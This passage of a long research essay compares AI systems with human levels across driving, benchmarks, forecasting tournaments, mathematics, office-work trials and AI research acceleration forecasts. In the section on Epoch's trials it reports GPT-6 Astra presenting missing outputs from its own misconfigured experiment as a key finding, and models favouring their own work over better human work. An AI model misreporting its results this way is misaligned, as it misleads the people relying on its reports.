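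None of these comparisons shows that the cars are superhuman, because no one can identify the best driver from crash records. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, but showing that a driver is no worse than average takes 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. The evidence does support the claim that the cars are much better than the average driver in the same places.

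### Limited areas and remote help

Operators choose where their cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the vehicles use only pre-mapped urban roads. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, and IIHS excluded motorways because Waymo didn't use them during the study period.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties and on the same types of road, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This removes much of the advantage of choosing easy streets, though the company can't yet adjust for the time of day. But a fair comparison in Phoenix is little evidence of how the cars would perform on an icy road in Minnesota. A new place can bring new rare cases, and engineers may have to repeat some of the work there.

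Driverless cars may still depend on remote staff. Karpathy says companies have "moved" the person to where passengers can't see them, although he admits he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo says that its cars contact remote staff for extra information in uncommon situations, and that an outside audit found the system to be autonomous by industry standards.

Whether the software or a remote worker prevented a crash makes little difference to someone deciding whether to take a ride. It matters more for measuring crossing time, because the record shows when a car with occasional human help became safer than the average driver, not when the software could be safer without that help. It also affects cost, since a service that needs many remote workers saves less labour.

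### Would more imitation need less engineering?

Waymo equips its cars with many sensors and detailed maps. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and a network that learns largely from recordings of human driving. Both use machine learning, so the difference is one of degree.

Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's programme, thinks Tesla's approach will spread more easily than Waymo's. He believes Waymo's many sensors gave it an early start, but that its cars aren't yet economical and its fleet is still small. A system that learned general driving skills from millions of drivers might need less preparation for each new city.

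The objection is that recordings of ordinary driving contain few rare cases. A system that copies human drivers can also drift into situations its examples don't cover, as described earlier for behavioural cloning. More recordings will include more rare cases, but developers still have to find them, check how the system handles them and prove that it is safe.

Patel suggested that the long wait may not recur, because much of the earlier work went into basic perception and common sense, which today's large models acquire from general training. Karpathy wasn't sure how much they really acquire this way, because they still make many mistakes.

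Public crash data can't yet show which approach needs less work. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and IIHS could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo. Tesla accounts for most of the reports involving driver assistance, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

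## General-purpose models and the steps between levels of expertise

A chess program does one job, so its record gives one crossing time, but a large language model can attempt thousands of jobs and may be at a different human level on each. Some researchers have tried to summarise a model's overall level by putting people and models on a common scale. Forecasting tournaments and trials of real office work provide two checks on the results, and the two checks disagree.

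### People as test-takers

Developers measure language models with hundreds of benchmarks, but few models have taken the same ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, devised a way to compare them anyway, called the Rosetta Stone framework. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores:

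expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2 and a = 1.5, a model with a capability of 1 should score 18%, a model at 2 should score 50% and a model at 3 should score 82%.

The calculation also works in reverse, for people as well as models. If a group of chemists scores 82% on the invented benchmark, they belong at 3, level with the strongest of those models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, used this idea in 2026 when it collected published human scores, sorted the people into groups and entered each group as though it were another model.

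| Group | Typical members | Capability | When leading models passed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average human | Online workers | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | People with or studying for a PhD in another subject | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | People with or studying for a PhD in the subject | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Several experts' combined results | 2.97 | Not yet |
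| Top performer | A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which scored 2.81. To reach 4.53 by October 2027, models would have to gain about 0.8 points a year. That is roughly the pace of the earlier steps, because the lab extended a straight line through the best models at each date. The line would bend if AI sped up AI research, which the next section discusses.

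The lab's 95% interval for the forecast, May 2027 to March 2028, looks far too narrow given how little is known about the human groups. The table is based on 14 human scores, between two and four per group. The top performers are the medallist, who got 90% on a mathematics test, and the best player of a geography game. One of the four scores for skilled generalists comes from a computer science student who got 40% on the same mathematics test, and one of the three scores for domain experts is an estimate by the test's creators.

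### Why a single scale fails

The lab left 8 of its 38 benchmarks out of the main analysis. When it put them back, the average human came out as more capable than the domain expert.

The cause is that different tasks are hard for people and for machines. The framework calls a benchmark difficult if AI models do badly on it, but some benchmarks that models did very badly on, such as predicting where a ball will roll in a picture, are trivial for people. Researchers had mostly given those benchmarks to ordinary volunteers, who scored up to 100% and so appeared highly capable. The skilled generalists had answered graduate-level science questions and scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing among four options.

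A single number cannot describe both a person who does well on the picture puzzles but badly on the science questions and a model that does the reverse. Leaving out the picture puzzles puts the human groups back in the expected order, but it also removes tests on which people beat the models. The dates in the table therefore apply only to technical and scientific questions.

### Four scales instead of one

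In late August 2026 the lab published a revision that gives every test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a weight w for each ability, a difficulty d and a floor g, which is the score that guessing would produce:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d))

A benchmark of abstract puzzles can now put nearly all its weight on one ability and a chemistry exam on another. The lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

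| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level biology, chemistry and mathematics | Above every human group | – |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks and freelance projects | About level with the skilled generalist | Pass the committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above the average human, below the experts | Domain expert's level in spring 2027, top performer's in mid-2028 |
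| Older question answering | Reading and common-sense tests from before 2024 | Below people, but no current leading model has taken these tests | – |

The revision also changes the estimate of when models passed domain experts. The first analysis put it in 2025, but on the new science scale, every model since 2023 scores above every human group. The lab says this is because the exams reward broad recall across a whole field, which few people have. On one chemistry benchmark, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, but the exams measure little of what a chemist does in research.

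By now the lab had gathered about 50 human scores, and it moved some of the old ones to different levels. It reclassified the Olympiad medallist from top performer to domain expert. On one general knowledge test, it now uses its old estimate for domain experts as the estimate for the best high-school students. These choices are reasonable, but they show that the names of the levels are more precise than the data behind them.

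Even with the new scores, only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks are filled. Many different sets of abilities fit data this sparse, so repeated runs of the calculation gave different answers. The lab therefore had to assume, for example, that an expert is at least as good as a generalist on every skill, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones.

Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups much lower on the agentic scale. In those runs, models were about to pass every human group in agentic work but were still below the average human on abstract puzzles. The data can't rule out either result, but in both, models are furthest ahead on exam-style science and furthest behind on unfamiliar puzzles.

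### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting gives a cleaner comparison, because events decide who was right and the people have a strong record. Metaculus, a website for forecasting, runs tournaments in which AI programs ("bots") answer questions about the coming months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom the site calls Pros, answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026 the comparison worked like this:

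1. The bots answered 297 questions. The Pros answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots.
2. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones couldn't help a bot into the team.
3. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.
4. Metaculus scored the two teams against each other once the answer was known.

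For a yes-or-no question, the score depends on the probability p that each team gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_Pros)

The bots' average score was −20 in spring 2025 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the Pros gave the right answer a probability of 80%, the bots would score −20 by giving it 65.5% and −0.26 by giving it 79.8%.

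| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots did not improve over the first four seasons, and Metaculus notes that their true level could have been about −15 throughout. Nearly all of the gap then closed within a year. Some of the change may come from the questions, which were new each season. If the 2026 questions were easy, both teams would have given the right answers high probabilities, and their scores would have been close anyway. But easy questions are unlikely to explain why the gap fell from 20 points to about 1 and the next result was also close.

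### What a tie means

The result of −0.26 is too imprecise to show that the teams are equal. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points in either direction, so the bots could be several points worse or better than the Pros. The spring result was more precise, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Both results rule out a deficit as large as the 20 points of 2025.

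The comparison is also between teams. In the individual rankings, four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring. Their result is more impressive because, with 274 bots competing, some had a good chance of ranking high by luck. The bots had reached the level of a panel of professionals without clearly passing the best person.

Adding more bots to the team made it worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08. Taking the median of many forecasts removes errors that differ between forecasters, but most of the extra bots were weaker, and bots may also share errors.

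Refinements to the bots, as well as better language models, seem to have contributed to the improvement. Metaculus enters its own bots, which use a plain prompt that has barely changed since 2024. At least one of them reached the top ten in every earlier tournament, but none did in spring 2026. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of news search in parallel and combined repeated forecasts, according to its maker. Metaculus doesn't attribute the bot's success to any of these features.

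### First and second in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the most popular tournament for people on Metaculus. Bots can enter but can't win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was in first place, with people second and third. When the contest ended in September, bots held the top two places. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that no AI had won it before.

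This is a real victory over a large field, but the test was less controlled than the one against the Pros. Leaderboard points add up across questions, so a program that answers every question has an advantage over a person who forecasts in their spare time. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the bot companies, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political and social questions, but he now thinks they are close.

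A second benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in past forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a result similar to the Metaculus one.

That result may be due in large part to copying. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether anyone improved on that price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a leading bot and the superforecasters' median. A program that repeated the price would have matched the best human and AI forecasters on these questions, so a tie between them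 is weak evidence of how well either can forecast without a crowd to copy.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the related objection that a system that follows market prices will overreact to the news whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the answer. It also cites Metaculus's Pros as leading "by a large margin", which is out of date after the 2026 seasons. Its point about time is harder to dismiss. All these tournaments use questions that resolve within months, so nobody can yet say how bots compare with people on questions about the next decade.

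### Contests in mathematics

AI systems also took only one year to go from silver to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In 2025, the company's Gemini Deep Think model scored 35, just enough for gold.

The improvement went beyond the seven-point rise in score. In 2024 people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. The 2025 model read the ordinary text and finished within the contest's time limit. It reached gold but still scored below the best students, who got full marks.

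Research mathematics has a higher human standard. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model solved six in June 2026, which was below the level of top mathematicians. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) puts the number at "six or seven". By August, however, de Neufville was citing AI's solutions to important open problems as a reason for changing his mind about forecasting.

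### Trying to automate a real job

A reader of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's first analysis objected that average people, generalists and experts are all still employable, even though models had supposedly surpassed them. The lab replied that its levels describe accuracy on closed-ended tests, not the ability to do a job.

Some benchmarks do use professional work. For GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. They found that the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality. Within months GPT-5.2 had matched the experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

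In that essay, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own work, and they failed all three:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. Two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, fixed some problems and introduced others. Ho decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier.
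- ChatGPT Atlas copied a finished article to a publishing site, which takes Ho about two hours of tedious work. It moved the main text but invented the footnotes.

Ho found writing the article easier than building the website would have been, yet he expected AI to take longer to master the writing. He gave AI an even chance of being able to build the website by about late 2027, publish the article by mid-2028, and write an article by late 2028 or early 2029.

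Epoch then turned this into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* an October 2026 version that gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the work on what they would check in a colleague's work. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

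*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor's standard in analysing a data centre. Whether a model had reached "human level" therefore again depended on which humans it was compared with.

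The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's capability index, which is closely related to the scale on which the lab placed its human groups. Yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's work. A common scale built from benchmarks can therefore miss differences that matter a great deal to an employer.

### What the models got wrong

The errors were mostly failures of judgement. In October GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Each step looked competent, but an experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read, while a human designer made a simple one.

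Hong found similar weaknesses in November. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters for refinement because a system that can't tell its work is worse is less likely to revise it. The preference also fits the near-chance choices between research proposals in TASTE.

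In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reached a compatible view after using the newest Claude model. He thinks it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. He says these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple mistakes or invented facts.

### Why test scores run ahead of work

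Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions or very similar ones in training, can explain only part of the gap. Hong and colleagues say that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, which surely raises some scores. But the bots tied with the Pros on Metaculus's questions, and nobody could have trained a model on those answers because the events hadn't happened yet. First Proof's problems were also unpublished.

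The narrowness of the tests explains more. Benchmarks need answers that someone can grade quickly, so their designers choose tidy tasks with clear instructions. Forecasting is also tidy, since the bot receives a precise question and returns a number. At Epoch, the models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Developers can also train models more easily on tasks with checkable answers, so models may be better at the tasks that are easy to test.

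Missing context is a third possible explanation. An employee knows what colleagues want, what the organisation has already published and which mistakes would be embarrassing. Ho thought that Claude's article suffered partly because Claude lacked information about his preferences. But missing context can't be the whole problem either, because his forty comments supplied much of the context and the article still failed. The chart also failed, even though Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples for it.

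The gap also depends on how much of a task has to be right. Suppose an employer checks ten things in a piece of work and a model gets each one right 82% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten will be right only 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). At 65% accuracy on each, the figure is about 1%. As with long sequences of decisions, a model can get most things right and still rarely produce work that is ready to use.

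Other trials show that AI success rates depend heavily on the standard applied. In an MIT study described by Fortune (2026), AI models from late 2025 produced work that was usable without edits on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of producing "superior" work never exceeded 50%. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole projects from freelance websites, the best agent at the end of 2025 met a professional standard on 2.5% of projects. The figure was still below 5% by mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*.

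Epoch's standard may be hard on the models, because people's first drafts often need revision too. Ho says he usually gets a lot of comments on his own. A fairer test would grade employees' first attempts on the same checklist. Without those scores, the results show how far a model is from work that Epoch would accept, but not exactly how far it is from matching a person.

The gap can shrink quickly. The share of checklist items that Anthropic's best model missed fell from 35% to 18% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, in results published less than a month apart. GPT-6.2 Astra made no such gain over its predecessor. With so few tasks, a single pair of scores is weak evidence of a trend. Hong and colleagues also warn that models may be passing the easier items first, in which case the remaining ones would take longer.

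Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

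## Why some crossings take months and others decades

The formula given earlier divides the gap between two human levels by the rate of progress. Most explanations of why crossing times differ concern either the gap or the rate. Others concern time the formula leaves out, such as the years it takes to prove that a driverless car is safe.

### Clear results and unlimited practice

Progress should be faster when success is easy to measure exactly, because engineers can test every change and keep the ones that work. Watson's team could score each new version on thousands of old clues, while Google's retinopathy team needed doctors to grade each photograph several times. But a good measure isn't enough to make progress fast. Every chess game has a clear result, and programs still took nine years to get from beating a grandmaster to beating the world champion.

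Developers also put more effort into improving whatever is measured. Grace (2013) warns in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that easily measured qualities may improve faster than the ones people care about. For example, it is easier to measure how well a program recognises speech in one setting than how many settings it works in. A system may therefore cross human level quickly on a benchmark without being able to do the harder part of the task, as Epoch's tests of office work suggest.

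Learning from self-play instead of human examples should also speed up improvement, since a program can generate as much experience as its developers can pay for. Within a day, AlphaGo Zero overtook a similar network trained on human games. But Watson and the ImageNet classifiers surpassed humans in a few years without self-play, and AlphaGo Master became superhuman after starting from human games. Self-play seems to help most when human examples run out or lead the program to copy bad habits.

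### Money, computing power and the size of the gap

Go is the best example of a sudden rise in resources speeding up progress. Grace reported that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades (a stone is a free move the weaker player gets at the start). Two years after that report, AlphaGo beat the European champion. It then gained about 1,700 rating points in 19 months, or nearly 1,100 a year, compared with about 44 a year for chess programs before Deep Blue.

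The width of the human range can't explain this difference. On these ratings, Go programs had to gain far more points in the final stage than chess programs, which needed only about 350. The Go ratings may exaggerate the gain, but even with a fifth of it, Go programs would have improved far faster than chess programs. DeepMind brought money, computing power and new methods to the problem at the same time, so the record can't show how much each contributed.

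More money doesn't always make progress faster, however. Companies spent heavily on self-driving cars for more than a decade before the public could ride in one without a driver.

The size of the gap helps explain why the crossing times for ImageNet and driving differ. Image classifiers had to halve their error rate about twice to get from an untrained person's accuracy to the practised labeller's, while a car that fails on 2% of its trips must halve its failure rate about ten times to match the average driver's crash rate.

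### Proof and permission

Crossings take longer when errors are more serious, because the system must meet a higher standard and people demand more evidence that it does. By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many trials. A chess program can lose in public for years without hurting anyone, so its developers never had to provide this kind of proof.

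Dependence on institutions adds further delays that better software does little to shorten. A US billing code for IDx-DR came three years after the system was authorised, and researchers in the Swedish mammography trial had to wait for cancers to appear. These delays affect when people can use a system, or know that it works, more than when it becomes skilled. The date of a medical product's widespread use is therefore not comparable with the date of a chess victory, which reflects when a system became skilled.

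The causes also tend to occur together. Games have exact results and allow easy practice, a program's losses harm no one, and no regulator has to give permission. Medicine and driving usually lack all four advantages. With so few well-documented cases, nobody can say how many years each cause adds. The most useful comparison is between chess and Go. Both games have these advantages, so computing power and methods are the most likely reasons one took longer than the other.

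### How much came from hardware and how much from software

Faster hardware and better algorithms both speed up progress. In 2018 AI Impacts still listed how much each contributes as an open research project, though Grace had already collected evidence from six areas, including chess, Go, factoring large numbers and physics simulations. In these areas, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms supplied about a third to a half of the total.

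The chess evidence shows how rough such estimates are. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of the program Belle against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points up to a rating of 2000, and fewer above it.

Later ratings isolate the effect of software. On the same number of processors, the best program of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best program of 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year. Almost all of that gain came in a single jump, so the period may not be typical. Grace concluded that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades and that about half of that gain came from hardware.

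If hardware had not improved, going from grandmaster to champion might have taken about eighteen years instead of nine. This estimate is uncertain because some methods are only worthwhile on fast machines.

Researchers usually measure software progress in machine learning as the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI points out that this fall comes from better data as well as better algorithms, so the common name "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading.

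In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI objects that the figure is sensitive to the choice of benchmark and threshold. In its own analysis, more than three-quarters of algorithmic progress came from using computing power better, and the rest from using data better.

Language models seem to have improved faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates of how quickly the necessary computing halves:

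| Source of the estimate | Halving time | Equivalent yearly reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | 7½ months | 3-fold |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | 6 months | 4-fold |

Amodei's figure is a guess, but all three figures suggest that better software alone would quickly reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of skill. They don't measure software's share of total progress, which also depends on how fast developers increase the computing they use.

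### Faster progress since reasoning models

Past crossing times are a poor guide to future ones if the rate of progress is changing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a change on four measures of AI skill. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, including a straight line and several that bend upwards, and checked how well each predicted the next six months.

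Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as ordinary ones.

The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The fourth, WeirdML V2, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration. This is consistent with practice on checkable problems driving the speed-up, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for this test, so it could have missed an acceleration.

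METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put their doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff for the assessment.

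Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

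METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it is also unclear how far the result applies to complex real-world work.

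Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. That explanation is hard to sustain once unreleased internal models are included.

At a faster rate, models would match "top performers" before October 2027, the date forecast in the previous section. That forecast assumed a gain of about 0.8 points a year, which would have left a gap of about 1.6 points in October 2025. At twice that rate, models would close the gap by October 2026. At METR's lower figure of 1.4 times, they would close it by about March 2027.

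### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training computing and from better software. If software normally supplies a share s of progress and now moves m times as fast, the overall speed is (1 − s) + sm. For that to equal 2 with no change in the growth of computing, m must be 1 + 1/s. This gives 3 if software's share is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds.
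2. Software progress needs experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, tripling software progress without extra computing for experiments requires labour to be 3², or 9, times as productive. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more labour. Cotra's rough figure for the present is 10.

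Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people can easily misjudge their own productivity. The second step also depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiments. If labour had 70% of the weight, it would need to be only about 5 times as productive to triple software progress.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) separately estimates that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with that conclusion.

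### Carrying the intervals over to AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, each crossing could make the next one faster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built this feedback into its models. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, far beyond the best human minds, during 2027.

For that scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task the best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of their methods started from the point when AI would reach roughly the best human level on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They then listed what such a system would still lack, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace each gap would take. These are Lifland's figures:

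| Remaining gap | Median, in months | 80% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that take people a long time | 18 | 2–144 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 0.5–18 |
| Work without ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 0.8–45 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 0.5–4 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.5–6 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 1–48 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 1–30 |

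The medians add up to about 42 months, compared with 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for a pair of professional forecasters. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, and the intervals are wide because the two had little data.

The model then shortened the wait by assuming that AI would speed up research along the way. A coding error made this effect too strong. In one example, AI raises the pace of progress from 1.1 to 8.5 times the normal rate. The pace halfway should have been 1.87 times normal, but the code gave 3.06. The error moved the median date by about nine months.

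The group's later AI Futures Model forecasts an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog in 2026, Lifland showed how much the results depend on a few assumptions. The table starts from the median assumptions of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo and changes them to Lifland's:

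| Assumption | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Effect of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | 4 months | 4.5 months | Automated coder moves from June to October 2028 |
| 80% time horizon an automated coder needs | 1 year | 125 years | Automated coder moves from October 2028 to December 2029 |
| Growth of research taste | 3.0 | 2.1 | Automated coder to superintelligence takes 1.75 years instead of 1 |

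Research taste means judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Once AI does all the coding, progress depends more on this judgement, and Lifland calls its growth "by far the most important parameter for takeoff". Research taste is also hard to measure, so researchers can't say precisely how fast it is growing. On TASTE, models chose between research proposals at close to chance, while on TasteVal the best model designed experiments better than the human baseline.

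The group has criticised its own methods too. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work u times as fast with AI, they estimate how long u − 1 takes to double. Starting from u = 1.5, one doubling of u − 1 would raise u to 2 and another would raise it to 3.

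Events have moved the forecasts both earlier and later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. But after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Both findings can be true, because AI can speed up research sooner than expected even if earlier scores on other measures fell behind.

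Automating research may not remove every limit. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that progress could still depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and combine the results. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

### Objections to the historical record

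Forecasters who extrapolate from past crossings rely on a small sample, and the cases were often chosen because progress had been fast. Grace's data on Boolean satisfiability problems show how large this bias can be. In these problems, a program must find true-or-false values that make a formula true, or show that none exist.

One researcher picked examples to illustrate the field's fast progress. The solving time for one of them fell from 40.66 seconds in 1994 to 0.02 seconds in 2001, a 2,000-fold improvement. In regular competitions between 2007 and 2011, solving times for repeated problems fell by about 19% a year, which would be only about a fourfold improvement over seven years. The periods differ, and faster computers may explain part of the 2,000-fold improvement, but these factors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

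Grace's remedy is to prefer contests that organisers planned before anyone knew the results. The ImageNet competition and Metaculus's tournaments were both planned this way, and progress was fast in both. Grace also thinks that a sample of successes can still show how fast progress gets at its best. But forecasters also need to know how often progress stalls, and they can't learn that from successes alone.

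Most of the cases are games, but the others vary just as widely. Forecasting bots closed most of a 20-point gap within a year, while driving took decades. The variation is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to games, and it would make an average of past crossings a poor guide to the next one.

The choice of endpoints is a harder problem, since it can change the ImageNet interval from one year to ten. Comparing rates instead of intervals helps, but it still requires choosing a unit. Grace notes that when progress slows on one measure, it is always accelerating on another. Machine translation, for example, seemed to improve more slowly over time when measured in percentage points, but a one-point gain at 90% accuracy arguably increases a program's usefulness more than the same gain at 30%.

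AI research also differs from the tasks in the historical record because it has no final score, its experiments cost money, and nobody has measured the gap between the best researchers and ordinary ones on a scale that also fits machines. METR's estimate avoids some of this difficulty by measuring the pace of AI development directly, without an analogy to chess or Go. But it gives only the rate, so forecasters still have to guess how far today's models are from a superhuman researcher.
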